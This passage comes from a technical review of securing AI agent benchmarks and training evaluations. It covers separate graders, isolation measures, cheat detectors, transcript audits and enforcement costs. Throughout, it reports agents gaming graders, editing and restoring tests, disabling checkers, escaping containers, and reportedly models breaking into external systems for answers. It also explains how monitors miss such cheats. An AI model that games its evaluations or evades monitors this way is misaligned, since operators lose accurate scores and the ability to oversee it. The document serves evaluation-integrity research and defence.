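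The reassurance depends on agents continuing to work on the task. When Bertran and colleagues let agents read the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, validation scores exceeded held-out scores by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Chen and colleagues saw the same with public labels in AgentPressureBench. Hiding the labels removes the easiest way to overfit, but an agent can still tune against the scores, as one did when it called its grader 128 times to adjust its thresholds. Hambardzumyan and colleagues themselves warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

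The AIRA2 comparison also tests only whether the search picks a good model, not whether the winning score is accurate. A search can pick well even when its scores are inaccurate. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, scores on the examples that agents could see were 15.2 points higher than hidden scores on the machine-learning tasks. Even so, choosing the attempt with the best visible score captured 71% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Similarly, agents' validation scores in the baseline study correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.40), but choosing by validation score recovered most of the gap between a typical attempt and the best one.

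For most workspaces, a fixed hidden split scored by a locked evaluator is good enough to guide the search, and the Ladder or one-bit answers are an easy addition if the split is small or the agent will make hundreds of submissions. The score that the team reports should come from data that played no part in choosing the winner, because even choosing among five equally good finalists on 1,000 fresh items inflates the winner's score by about 1.1 points when their scores are independent.

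That final set can be used only once. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) keeps its held-out examples and scores out of the agents' memory and out of every later decision. If anyone uses those examples or scores to guide a revision, they become part of the search, and the revised model needs a new held-out set.

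## Grading in a separate environment

File permissions and protected copies work only if the operator has found every path to the evaluator and the test data. A separate grader avoids much of that searching. It runs in another container or on another machine and receives only the agent's submission. The agent can't edit the evaluator (an evaluator lock) or read the test labels (train-side denial) because neither is in its environment.

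Moving the grader elsewhere does not guarantee both. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VibeTraining-Bench*, compared nine benchmarks in which AI agents improve other AI systems. They rated two of them, RSIBench-Data and Agent² RL-Bench, as running evaluation separately from training but not keeping the final test out of reach during development. Agents in such a set-up cannot touch the scoring code but may still be able to learn from the test. Only AI4AI-Bench and VibeTraining-Bench itself met both conditions in full. (For two others, which train no model, the first condition did not apply.)

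### The procedure in ReproBAIT

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can rebuild published AI tools for biology from a paper or just its abstract. Each agent has 12 hours, one graphics processor and the training data. The tools are ProteinMPNN, which designs amino-acid sequences to fit a given protein shape; RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein shapes; and a closed-source program that designs molecules. Agents submit a trained model with the code to run it, so the grader has to run untrusted code.

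Grading works as follows:

1. **Separate pods.** Every attempt uses two pods, which are groups of containers that run as a unit. The agent works in one, and the other contains the held-out data and the scoring code. The agent's pod can reach only an approved list of addresses for installing software packages. The scorer's pod has no network access.
2. **Stopping the agent.** Before grading, the system ends the agent and all its background processes, so the model can no longer change.
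3. **First fingerprint.** The system hashes the submitted files.
4. **Predictions without answers.** The submitted code runs in the scorer's pod under an unprivileged account that cannot read the answers.
5. **Trusted metric.** The system ends any processes the submitted code has left running, and a trusted process then calculates the score. For RFdiffusion3, the submitted code saves its protein shapes to files, and the trusted process scores those files.
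6. **Second fingerprint.** The system hashes the submission again and rejects it if anything has changed.

Once a submission's code runs in the grader's container, no container boundary separates it from the answers. Steps 4 and 5 are therefore still needed, though they are easy to skip because a separate container already looks safe. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to write a program that plans movements for a walking robot. The grader ran the program and then checked the movements on a simulated robot. The submitted program altered the file describing the robot to make the robot almost weightless, so that nearly any movement would pass. This would not have affected a trusted process that scored saved movements using its own copy of the file.

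A saved model can also cause this problem, because some common model file formats allow code to run when the file is loaded. Zheng and colleagues could not match 43% of their exploit episodes to a known enabling condition. In about a fifth of those unmatched episodes, the grader loaded the agent's file in such a format. A grader should load the model inside the unprivileged process or accept only formats that store plain numbers.

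#### When the metric needs the answer

Step 4 has an exception for perplexity, a ProteinMPNN metric that measures how well a model predicts the real sequence. A model that guesses evenly among the 20 amino acids has a perplexity of 20, a perfect predictor has 1, and the published tool has 4.05. To calculate perplexity, the grader must pass the real sequence to the agent's function, which returns the probability of that sequence. A function that returned a probability of 1 for any sequence would get a perfect score.

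The grader therefore starts with probes that contain no answers. They include random inputs and a check that the probabilities add up correctly. It then calculates perplexity in a fresh process, so the code that designs sequences never has the real ones in memory. Sequence recovery, the main metric, doesn't require this exception because the grader can compare the designed sequence with the real one after the agent's code has finished.

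#### Preparing the agent's data

The reliability of a separate grader also depends on what data the operator leaves in the agent's environment. For ProteinMPNN, Muthupandiyan and colleagues removed every protein associated with the held-out groups from the agent's copy of the archive and emptied the file that lists those groups. They split the data by structural family so that close relatives of the test proteins would not appear in training. A random split could have left near-copies in the training data, as in the BAITBENCH tasks, and the grader would not have detected them.

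### How often the grader uses the final test

Three recent systems keep the final test outside the agent's workspace but use it very differently.

| System | Feedback while the agent works | Use of the final test |
|---|---|---|
| ReproBAIT | The agent scores its own model with supplied tools | Once per attempt, at the end |
| VibeTraining-Bench | Scores and full records on validation problems | Once per run, at the end |
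| MELD | Held-out score of every candidate | Every candidate |

In VibeTraining-Bench, an agent has 16 or 24 hours and eight GPUs to improve a system built on a 9-billion-parameter language model. The agent can change the training data, the training code and, on two of the five tasks, the program that runs the model. A grader in another container scores candidate systems on validation problems as often as the agent asks, but grading time counts towards the limit. When the agent finishes, it chooses one candidate, and the grader runs it once on the hidden test without returning feedback.

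The grader also returns the model's full attempt at each validation problem, and only a written rule stops the agent from training on these attempts. An agent that broke the rule would make its validation scores unreliable and might choose a worse candidate. The final score would still be a valid measure of that candidate, because the test uses different problems.

The single final test matters because validation scores predicted the winner poorly. GPT-6-Astra had the best validation score on three of the five tasks and tied for best on a fourth, but it came first on only one of the final tests. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-6-Astra solved 13 of 50 validation problems and Kimi-K3 solved 12. On the final test, Kimi-K3 scored 22.4% and GPT-6-Astra scored 13.5%. With 50 problems and a success rate near 25%, the standard error is about six percentage points, so a one-problem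 lead is little evidence that one model is better.

*MELD* sends every candidate to its private evaluator and reports the best held-out score from each run, averaged over three runs. Its research agents also update their own weights using these scores, so the test set guides the search. The agents never see a label, but repeated scoring can still inflate the best score.

Every system in the MELD comparison had the same number of scored candidates, so the comparison is fairer than the absolute scores. The problem remains, though, because only MELD and one of the four other systems train on the scores. Large differences, such as 93.5 against 84.5 on a task of driving a car up a hill, would probably remain without this advantage. On MNLI, a language-understanding task, MELD led by 84.23% to 84.22%, a difference too small to be meaningful.

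### What a trustworthy score requires

Zheng and colleagues divide score integrity into seven dimensions, each with its own kind of failure. They derived the dimensions by tracing known exploits from the agent's first action to the final score. Exploits belong to the same dimension only if they break the same boundary and need the same evidence and repair.

| Dimension | Requirement | Example of a failure in model training |
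|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent cannot see protected material | Test labels sit in a readable folder |
| Authority | The agent cannot control anything that belongs to the grader | The agent can edit the evaluator |
| Handoff | Only the declared submission reaches the grader | Scoring picks up a stray file from the workspace |
| Reward provenance | The official score comes from the trusted grader | The runner reads the score from a log the agent can write |
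| Failure handling | A crash, timeout or malformed result never counts as a pass | The evaluator ignores items with no prediction |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files reveal nothing protected and do not affect later runs | Item-by-item test results remain for the next round |
| Semantic adequacy | A submission that passes has done the intended task | A lookup table passes as a trained model |

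An evaluator lock covers authority and reward provenance, and also much of handoff if it scores from a clean directory. Train-side denial covers only part of observation, because it restricts the training code but not necessarily the agent. Over several rounds, train-side denial also depends on release and reset, because information can leak through an edited evaluator. Even a full lock does not cover failure handling or semantic adequacy.

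### Six isolation measures compared

The earlier finding that read-only files would help in only about a third of the relevant tasks comes from Zheng and colleagues' comparison of six common isolation measures, each used alone. The comparison covered 178 task packages (each a task's files and settings) with 419 exploit episodes in total. A measure counted as fixing a package on a given dimension only if it would have blocked every episode in that package that used that dimension.

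| Measure used alone | Result | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate grader | Fixed 82–95% of the exposed packages on observation, authority, handoff and reward provenance | Full lock |
| Grader's files hidden until grading | Achieved most of the separate grader's effect on observation | Train-side denial, extended to the agent |
| Read-only task files | Fixed a third of the packages exposed on authority | Part of an evaluator lock |
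| Unprivileged account for the agent | Fixed about half on observation and half on authority | Part of both locks |
| System-call hardening | Fixed about 2% | Neither, but protects the container around them |
| Blocked outbound network | Fixed about 2% | Train-side denial for public copies |

The separate grader was the only measure that fixed any packages on handoff, reward provenance, or release and reset. Read-only files narrowed some handoff and provenance routes without closing them. Hiding the grader's files worked so well on observation because most leaks came from files left in the agent's environment. A team that cannot run a second container can still get much of the benefit by copying in the test files only after the agent has stopped.

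The unprivileged account hides a file only if the file's permissions exclude that account. System-call hardening, which limits the requests a process can make to the operating system, fixed two packages, both of which had let agents escape through the service that controlled their container. Zheng and colleagues also tried a fresh environment for each trial and limits on computing resources, but neither fixed any packages.

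#### How far the percentages carry over

These figures are counterfactual, since Zheng and colleagues did not rerun the agents with each measure in place. An agent that finds one route closed may look for another, so 82–95% estimates the share of known routes that a separate grader closes, not how much cheating it would prevent. Some dimensions also have small samples. Only 38 packages were exposed on reward provenance, so one package changes that percentage by 2.6 points.

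Few of the tasks involve training a model. Of the 178 packages, 146 came from Terminal-Bench 3 and the rest from two other collections of general computer work. The shortage of training tasks probably affects the network result most. Blocking the network did little in this sample because nearly all the exploits were local, whereas agents in PostTrainBench and AIRA2 downloaded public test data. A public dataset is an obvious place to look for the answers to a machine-learning task, so a network block is likely to have a much larger effect than 2% on such tasks.

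The ranking of the measures is more likely to carry over to other tasks than the percentages are, because a separate grader keeps the evaluator and the labels out of the agent's environment on any task.

### Routes around a separate grader

Zheng and colleagues also tested the measures in a formal model, a simplified mathematical description of an evaluation that a program can check exhaustively. In the model, a separate grader blocked all failures of observation, handoff and reward provenance. In the real tasks, between 5% and 18% of the packages exposed on each of the first four dimensions still had an open route. The model leaves out details such as the contents of a permitted submission.

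One such route is a submission that contains settings for its own check. In one theorem-proving task, the grader was isolated and rebuilt the project from scratch, but the agent's source code included an instruction that turned off part of the proof checker, so an invalid proof received full marks. The same could happen in model training if the grader reads its evaluation settings from the submitted folder.

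An agent can also get the answers from a public copy. In a task on matching customer records, an agent found the hidden labels in the task's public repository and converted them into the required format. The submission was correct and came through the permitted channel, so the grader gave it full marks. In an honest run on the same task, an agent built a matching program from the supplied records and got the same score.

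A network block would stop the download but can't remove what the agent's language model learned in training. In ReproBAIT, a language-model judge found clear signs of memorized implementation details in 7 of 72 attempts and suggestive signs in another 17. Most of these 24 were attempts at ProteinMPNN, the oldest and most widely copied of the tools. The judge was weaker than the agents it examined, and some flags may reflect details from the paper, since agents that had the full paper were flagged slightly more often. Still, memorization plausibly contributes to scores on tasks based on public work.

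The isolation system can itself have weaknesses. In one task, an unprivileged agent found that the service managing its container accepted requests from inside the container, and used the service to put a file in a protected output folder. The grader's validity check rejected the file, and the score was zero. The task's author could not have found the flaw by reviewing the task's files, because the service does not appear in them. Every benchmark that uses the same container set-up has the same flaw.

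An agent can also reach systems that the operator doesn't control. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to get an evaluation's answers.

### Failures counted as passes

None of the six measures fixed failure handling or semantic adequacy in any package. Both depend on how the grader interprets a result, so changing who can access the grader doesn't affect them.

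A grader handles failures incorrectly when it treats anything other than a correct answer as success. The submission may crash, run out of time or return the wrong number of predictions, or the grader may skip a test without recording a failure. Suppose a model returns no valid prediction for 200 of 1,000 test items and gets 720 of the other 800 right. Its accuracy is 72%, but a grader that drops the missing items reports 90%. This can happen without any intent to cheat, for example if the model runs out of memory on large images.

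A grading rule that counts a failure as a pass is often the last step in an exploit that began with a different weakness. In 21 of the 110 episodes that began and ended with different weaknesses, the agent first gained control of trusted files and then benefited from such a rule. In another 13, it first got undeclared material to the grader. A separate grader would probably have blocked the first step in many of these episodes, but a submission that happened to crash in the right way would still pass.

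The remedy is to decide in advance how to score each kind of failure. ReproBAIT gives zero for a sequence that is missing, empty, invalid or the wrong length. It leaves the result unscored if the grader or its infrastructure is at fault, so an honest submission isn't penalised. VibeTraining-Bench gives zero for timeouts and execution failures. During validation, it also returns the number of problems each score is based on, which makes a shrinking denominator easy to spot.

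### Scoring rules that accept the wrong thing

ReproBAIT also gives an example of a score that was correct and well protected but awarded for the wrong achievement. The RFdiffusion3 task asked agents to train a model that generates new protein shapes. For each shape, the grader designs an amino-acid sequence, predicts how that sequence would fold and checks whether the result closely matches the shape. The score is the share of 100 shapes that pass.

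GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a lookup table of known proteins in all six of its attempts. Real proteins fold into their own shapes, so they pass this test easily. The submissions scored between 89.5% and 105.3% of the published tool's result, although 86–98% of their shapes were nearly identical to entries in the public protein database. Locking the grader and its held-out data would not have made a difference, because the agent could build the table from the 51,000 protein structures it had legitimately received for training.

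Muthupandiyan and colleagues found the problem because they also measured how closely each shape matched known proteins, and they did not count these attempts as successes. If the main score had excluded near-copies, only about 14 of the 100 shapes could have counted even in the most original attempt. The researchers used similar checks in the molecular-design task, because its main metric, the share of chemically valid molecules, would reward a program that repeated one valid molecule. They also measured how many molecules were distinct and how many were absent from the training data, and both figures were high in all 24 attempts.

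A weak rule can also give an honest attempt too high a score. Claude Opus 5 trained a real model for the RFdiffusion3 task, and its two best attempts reached 57.9% and 60.0% of the published tool's score. Almost all of their shapes consisted of helices and had none of the flat sheets found in 98 of the published tool's 100 shapes. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest that such shapes may be easier to refold, which would inflate the score.

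When designers test an evaluator before locking it, they can also check for these weaknesses by submitting the easiest results an agent could produce, such as a copy of the training data, a constant prediction or the output of an existing public model. If any of them scores well, the task needs another metric or a rule about how the agent may produce its result. The grader can't check such a rule, for example a ban on using a public model, from the predictions alone.

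## Deciding whether a run was clean

To decide whether a finished run's score can be trusted, Atinafu and Cohen use the evaluator's hash, the log of files that the training code requested, and the gap between the reported and true metrics. Their detectors then give the run one of five labels: clean, evaluator tampering, train/test leakage, an attempt blocked by the policy, or inconclusive drift. Inconclusive drift means a gap between the metrics with no sign of tampering or leakage.

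### From evidence to label

A reviewer can apply much the same rules by hand:

1. Compare the evaluator's hash with the one the runner recorded before the run. A changed hash points to tampering.
2. Search the file log for training code that requested test files, or files that give away test answers. If the system granted the request, the run has leakage. If it refused, the run has a blocked attempt.
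3. Compare the reported metric with the true one. A gap supports a finding of tampering if the hash has also changed. A gap with no other evidence is drift.
4. If all three checks find nothing, label the run clean.

| Label | Evaluator hash | Training code's requests for test files | Reported metric | True metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Unchanged | None | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| Evaluator tampering | Changed | None | 0.950 | 0.820 |
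| Train/test leakage | Unchanged | One, granted | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Blocked attempt | Unchanged | One, refused | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| Inconclusive drift | Unchanged | None | 0.823 | 0.820 |

The clean, tampering and leakage rows use the earlier example of a model that gets 820 of 1,000 test items right. For the blocked attempt, suppose the training script tries to load every file in the data folder. The system blocks access to the test file, and the script continues with the other files. The score can still be accepted, but someone should check whether the agent wrote the loading code or it came with the task.

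Suppose the evaluator and the reference code each run the model on a graphics processor, where rounding can differ slightly between runs. This drift changes the predictions for three borderline images, so the scores differ by 0.003. Scoring the saved model several more times with each script would show whether the gap changes from run to run.

Atinafu and Cohen define the labels as mutually exclusive, but a run can involve both tampering and leakage, as their scripted attacks did in the mutable regime. It is safer to keep a separate flag for each finding and treat the label as a summary.

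Under an evaluator lock, the two metrics always match, and a changed hash means only that an edit was made that did not affect the official score. To find out how the edit would have changed the score, a team can save the number the workspace's evaluator printed.

A clean label means only that these three checks found nothing. They would miss, for example, the test questions that some PostTrainBench agents wrote into their own scripts.

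### The benign controls

To measure false alarms, Atinafu and Cohen ran a control agent that makes no edits. It completed 120 episodes for each combination of regime and backbone, 960 in all, and the detectors never reported tampering or leakage. In the mutable regime, however, the two metrics disagreed in 7 of 120 episodes with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. Treating every disagreement as cheating would have produced 11 false alarms in those 240 episodes.

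The cause of these gaps is unclear. Atinafu and Cohen suggest errors in the test labels or small differences in how the dataset was reproduced. But if both metrics use the same labels, a wrong label cannot make them disagree. Atinafu and Cohen also explain that drift can appear only where the evaluator reports its own score, which is why it did not appear in the two regimes with a locked evaluator. But the evaluator also reports its own score under train-side denial, and none of those 240 episodes showed drift.

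Chance is unlikely to explain why all 11 cases of drift fell in the mutable regime. If drift were equally common under both regimes and the episodes were independent, this would happen only about once in 2,300 tries. The control agent changed nothing, so the cause is probably the framework or the run conditions, such as a different software version. Repeating the 11 episodes under both regimes with the same random seeds would be a good way to look for it.

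#### False alarms on honest edits

A control that makes no edits can't show how often the detectors mistake an honest edit for tampering. The evaluator's hash stays the same, and the original training script requests only the files its designers intended. The zero false-positive rate shows that the hashing and logging don't flag a run in which the agent does nothing.

An ordinary agent might edit the evaluator to print the accuracy for each class, so it can see where the model fails. This changes the evaluator's hash but not the score. The agent might also normalise its images using averages over the whole dataset, including the test images, which counts as leakage even if it barely affects the model.

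A better control would deliberately include harmless edits. A team could prepare about twenty, apply each in a fresh workspace and count the alarms. When an evaluator has changed, the team can run the original and edited versions on the same saved model to see whether the edit altered that model's score. A person can then read the edit to judge whether it was innocent.

Some researchers have used real agent runs as controls. To test its AI monitors, METR (2025) built MALT, a dataset containing natural examples of reward hacking and many runs confirmed as benign. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* presents HackDetect, an audit in which a language model judges evidence from finished runs. On one set of machine-learning tasks, its verdicts matched all 21 human labels, including cases where an agent read a held-out file but did not use it in the submission.

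HackDetect did less well at detecting whether agents had copied a published solution in 53 runs from a science benchmark. It caught 29 of 38 copies and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions. The other three runs relied on memorised answers and were out of scope. Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 0.94, mainly because most of the runs were copies. If only 50 of 1,000 runs were copies, the same error rates would give about 38 correct flags and 158 false ones. Twelve genuine solutions are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, but the example shows why a detector needs testing on a realistic share of honest runs.

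### An exposed route and a used one

A workspace can give an agent a way to get a false score that the agent doesn't use. In the record-matching task described earlier, one of the two successful runs was honest. Discarding every run from a vulnerable workspace would lose that result too.

BenchShield therefore separates the two findings. Zheng and colleagues give each run one of four verdicts:

- **Checked:** the run and its evidence pass all the checks.
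- **VectorExposed:** the task has a possible route to a false score, but nothing shows that the agent used it.
- **AgentViolation:** the agent used a forbidden route or tried to.
- **Inconclusive:** the evidence is missing or contradictory, or the system doesn't support the set-up.

HackDetect also checks whether the shortcut improved the score. Suppose a training script opens the test file only to count its rows. Atinafu and Cohen's rules label this leakage because training code read a test file. BenchShield would report a violation if the task forbids the read. HackDetect would record that the agent used an exposed route but would not label the score misleading. A team choosing a model mainly needs to know whether the score is right, while a team studying agents' conduct also needs to know about attempts that did not improve the score.

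The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its own evaluation records for cheating and found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, it found eight instances of OpenAI's o4-mini editing the test code. The edits had no effect because the scoring system restored the tests before grading.

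If an agent used a shortcut, a rerun without it can measure how much the shortcut changed the score. HackDetect subtracts the score without the shortcut from the score with it. In the leakage example, retraining under train-side denial would lower the accuracy from 0.99 to about 0.82, a difference of about 0.17.

#### BenchShield's test

Zheng and colleagues tested the verdicts on 60 tasks that needed evidence from the run itself. They planned three runs for each task: an honest run with no exposed route, an honest run with an exposed route, and an exploit. Of the 180 planned runs, 36 were impossible or would not start, which left 144.

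| Type of run | Checked | VectorExposed | AgentViolation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no exposed route | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, exposed route | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

BenchShield abstained on 18 of the 144 runs and classified 121 of the other 126 correctly, or 96%. Counting the abstentions as failures lowers its accuracy to 84%. No exploit received a Checked verdict, but BenchShield wrongly flagged 3 of the 50 honest runs that had an exposed route. That is a rate of 6%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 2% to 16%.

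Accuracy could be lower on everyday runs. The exploits were replays of known cases, and the honest runs either executed the task's reference solution or came from an agent given guidance drawn from it, so the honest runs probably contained fewer false starts than ordinary work.

Zheng and colleagues also tried a detector given only the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome. It was right 36% of the time, while guessing would be right about 50% of the time on a balanced sample. It missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, by majority vote over three trials. A transcript shows what an agent attempted but may not show whether the grader used the altered file or whether the attempt affected the score. The detector's sample came from 26 tasks and was not the same set of 144 runs, so the gap between 36% and 96% is only a rough measure of what the extra evidence adds.

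### Records the agent cannot edit

Evidence from a run is reliable only if the agent could not alter it. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) checked coding agents against a record kept outside their containers. The host computer reruns the tests on a copy of the finished work, counts network traffic and keeps a log of every tool call. It signs the log digitally, so any later change makes the signature check fail.

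The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, so any pass on an altered task was a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), compared with 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. Ghosh then compared ways of detecting cheats, using 55 cheats and 202 honest passes:

| Detector | Cheats caught | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge with the full record | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
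| Language-model judge with only the agent's final report | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Fixed rules applied to the host's record | 27 of 55 | 5 of 202 |

The fixed rules did poorly because every cheat was a special case in the agent's own code. Recognising one requires understanding what the code is for, but the rules mostly looked for changed files, forbidden reads and copied test values. Hashes and file logs in a machine-learning workspace have the same weakness.

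The final report worked as well as the full record because agents admitted the cheat whenever Ghosh asked for a report. Sonnet and Opus cheated 52 times and never mentioned it before that request. Asking each agent what it changed and what the user should know is therefore an easy addition to any review. Relying on the answer alone would be unwise, since these were plain cheats on single-function tasks by models from one company.

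These results look much better than the 36% for BenchShield's transcript-only detector. Both studies used recent Claude models as judges, so the judge's ability is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In Truthgate, the judge had to recognise a special case in a short program, whereas many of BenchShield's exploits depended on how the grader treated a file, which the transcript might not show.

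#### Edits that disappear

In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet changed the test file so that the impossible test would pass, ran the tests and restored the file in its next step. The finished files showed no trace of this. Hashes taken only before and after a run would match, so a reviewer would conclude that nobody had changed the test file.

An agent can edit the evaluator to leak test data and then restore the original, so the runner should hash the evaluator after every tool call and store the hashes outside the workspace. Other kinds of exploit can start late in a run. In those that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through, so a check at the start would have missed most of them.

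In another demonstration by Ghosh, a scripted agent that could edit its own transcript read a planted fake password and sent it out of the container. A simple keyword detector, standing in for a judge, caught this in the original transcript but missed it after the agent rewrote the file. The signed record still contained the calls. An unsigned copy that the agent could not reach also contained them, and was enough for detection. The signature adds protection against later changes to the record.

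Agents may seldom edit their transcripts in practice. Sonnet never did in 40 runs where it could, which puts the rate below about 9% for that model and set-up. Keeping the logs out of reach is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and removes the need to trust the agent not to alter them.

Telling an agent that its session is recorded can also change its behaviour. On 60 impossible tasks, adding the sentence "This session is recorded" cut Sonnet's cheats from 22 to 6. An instruction not to special-case the tests cut the number of cheats to 1. Cheating rates measured with such a notice may therefore be lower than the rates without one.

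### Audits of scientific machine-learning runs

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to audit work closer to ordinary model training. In their testbed, AGENT4SCI, agents try to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, with eight GPUs and 12 hours per run.

In a pilot, agents worked directly in the original research repositories and severely gamed 5 of 12 tasks. They reported results on a favourable part of the test set, used test data to choose models, changed the metric or hard-coded outputs. The researchers then rebuilt the tasks so that the working agent no longer had the test data, a separate agent scored its submission, and a third agent audited the run. The auditors flagged none of the main runs.

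The auditor's instructions are a useful template for reviewing a long run:

1. Work out from the paper, the repository and the task description how the evaluation is supposed to work.
2. Read the agent's whole log in order, including attempts that it later reversed.
3. Compare anything suspicious with the code that the agent submitted.
4. For each finding, give its position in the log, the agent's stated reasoning, the relevant code and a severity rating.

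To check the auditors, the researchers had models from three companies re-audit 40 runs. All 120 verdicts were clean. The same models also caught the cheating in all five known cases from the pilot, and people agreed with the auditors on 15 sampled clean reports.

Catching all five known cases is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 57%, by the Wilson interval, and the pilot cases were fairly blatant. The fall from 5 of 12 tasks to zero can't be credited to any single change, because the researchers repaired the repositories, removed the test data and separated the scoring at the same time. They acknowledge that their audits might miss subtler behaviour, such as a self-serving reading of the task.

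### NIST's advice on reviewing transcripts

People can't read every transcript when agents work for hours, and spot checks can miss rare cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using language models to find suspicious runs and having people check those runs. CAISI deliberately started with reviewers that flagged too much, because it could remove false alarms later but might never learn about cases the reviewers missed.

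NIST's tool sends each transcript to three models. Each model gives a confidence from 1 to 10 for any kind of cheating it finds, with a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. NIST reports detections with an average confidence of at least 5. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's mistake, but it can hide a correct warning. Scores of 10, 1 and 1 average 4, which is below the cut-off. A person should probably look at any run on which the models disagree that strongly. CAISI, which is part of NIST, used disagreements to find unclear rules.

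Reviewer models also made fewer mistakes when CAISI gave them the task's outcome, its intended solution, and examples of what to flag and what not to flag. For a machine-learning workspace, this context should include which data the agent may read, which files it may edit, and whether it may use the test inputs without their labels. A reviewer model needs these rules to judge whether opening a test file is cheating.

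Once people have confirmed a violation, the team can discard the run or count it as a failure. CAISI suggests discarding such runs when violations are rare and automatically scoring them as failures when violations are common. If 10 of 100 runs cheated and 45 of the other 90 succeeded, discarding the cheating runs gives a success rate of 50%, while counting them as failures gives 45%.

Inconclusive runs need different treatment, because a missing log is not evidence of cheating. If the metrics disagree, rescoring the saved model with an unmodified evaluator may resolve the discrepancy. If the file log is incomplete, rescoring on the same test split can't rule out leakage, so the team needs fresh test data or a new run that blocks access to the test data during training.

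## What enforcement costs

Enforcement adds time to a run and can also require hardware, training data, model fees and staff hours. Atinafu and Cohen timed all four regimes. Their largest figure, a slowdown of 25–31%, probably overstates the time added by locking the evaluator.

### Runtime under the four regimes

Atinafu and Cohen compared each regime's median episode time with that of the mutable regime. If an episode takes a fraction x longer, the number of episodes per hour falls to 1/(1 + x) of what it was. A 25% increase in episode time therefore means 20% fewer episodes per hour, and a 31% increase means about 24% fewer.

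| Regime and agent | Extra median time | Episodes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Full lock, control agent that makes no edits | About 2% | About 2% fewer |
| Train-side denial, unscripted agents | Small single-digit percentage | A few percent fewer |
| Evaluator lock or full lock, unscripted agents | 25–31% | 20–24% fewer |

A team that ran 100 episodes a day without restrictions would run about 76 to 80 with a locked evaluator. This is approximate because throughput depends on the mean episode time, and these figures are medians.

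A locked workspace can produce more usable scores even if it runs fewer episodes. The unscripted agents compromised half of their scores when they could edit the evaluator, so 100 unrestricted episodes gave about 50 scores free of tampering. In the same time, a locked workspace would give 76 to 80. On these figures, the lock yields more usable scores once agents tamper in more than 20–24% of episodes. That threshold is too high for most teams, because it assumes they can identify and discard every false score without any effort. If the lock really slows work by only 2%, the threshold is also about 2%.

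### Does the lock cause the slowdown?

Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference between 2% and 25–31% to the agents' behaviour. Unscripted agents patch files and rerun code, which causes more evaluations, and the locked regimes add trusted checks and metric calculations to those evaluations.

Rerunning training and evaluation more often can't alone explain the increase. If an agent does both five times instead of once, checks take five times as long, but so does everything else, and the overhead stays at 2%. The percentage rises only if the agent evaluates many times for each training run. If one trusted check takes 2% of a control episode, an unscripted agent would need at least 12 to 16 checks per training run to add 25–31%, and more if the evaluations themselves take noticeable time. The paper doesn't report the number of evaluations per episode, but it describes an episode as a set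 of patches followed by training and evaluation, which doesn't suggest a dozen checks.

It is also unclear what extra computation the lock requires. The runner computes a true metric in every regime, so the lock mainly changes which copy of the code runs.

Alternatively, tampering may have made the unrestricted episodes faster. An evaluator that prints a fixed number, or crashes after a faulty edit, never runs the model on the test set, while the pristine copy used under a lock always does. If so, part of the 25–31% slowdown is the time it takes to run the real evaluation. This would explain why the control agent, which never tampered with the evaluator, barely slowed down, and why train-side denial, which leaves the evaluator editable, added so little time.

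A median can exaggerate this effect when about half of the episodes are affected. Suppose 121 of 240 unrestricted episodes take 8 minutes because of a broken evaluator and the other 119 take 10 minutes. If the lock makes every episode take 10 minutes, the median rises from 8 to 10 minutes, or 25%, but the mean rises by only 11%.

This explanation is a guess. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the increase to a systematic shift in runtimes rather than a few slow episodes, which fits either explanation.

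A few measurements would settle the question:

- **Replayed edits.** The runner could record the patches from one set of episodes and apply the same patches under every regime. Any difference in time would then come from enforcement, because the agent's choices would be identical.
- **Time by phase.** Separate timings for the language model, training, the workspace's evaluator and the trusted check would show where the extra minutes go.
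- **Counts.** The number of training runs, evaluations and trusted checks per episode would test Atinafu and Cohen's explanation directly.
- **Edited and unedited evaluators.** If tampering saves time, unrestricted episodes with an edited evaluator should be shorter than the rest. The comparison has to be made within each agent design, since the two designs may also differ in speed.

### Short runs and long runs

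The three tasks in the study are small enough to run on a single RTX 6000 Ada graphics card. The overhead could be higher in a large training run, which may read data from shared storage through many processes at once and leave several GPUs idle while one process scores the model. It could also be lower, because a large run spreads any fixed overhead over many more hours.

Suppose the runner needs two minutes to create a clean directory, load the model and score it. That adds 20% to a ten-minute training run and cuts throughput from six runs an hour to five, which is a serious burden. It adds a negligible 0.3% to a ten-hour run.

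The delay also depends on the number of checks. If the agent requests an official score 30 times during the ten-hour run and waits for each one, the checks take an hour, or 10% of the training time. Scoring intermediate versions on the validation split inside the workspace avoids most of this delay.

Grading can also take longer than training. In the harness behind *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, the agent's script had a 30-minute limit but grading had none, and scoring one attempt took up to 3.7 hours. This slowed the experiment but didn't change any scores. A grader therefore needs its own time limit, which the operator should test on known good submissions before any agent uses the grader, so that slow but valid work doesn't fail.

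### Tracing file access

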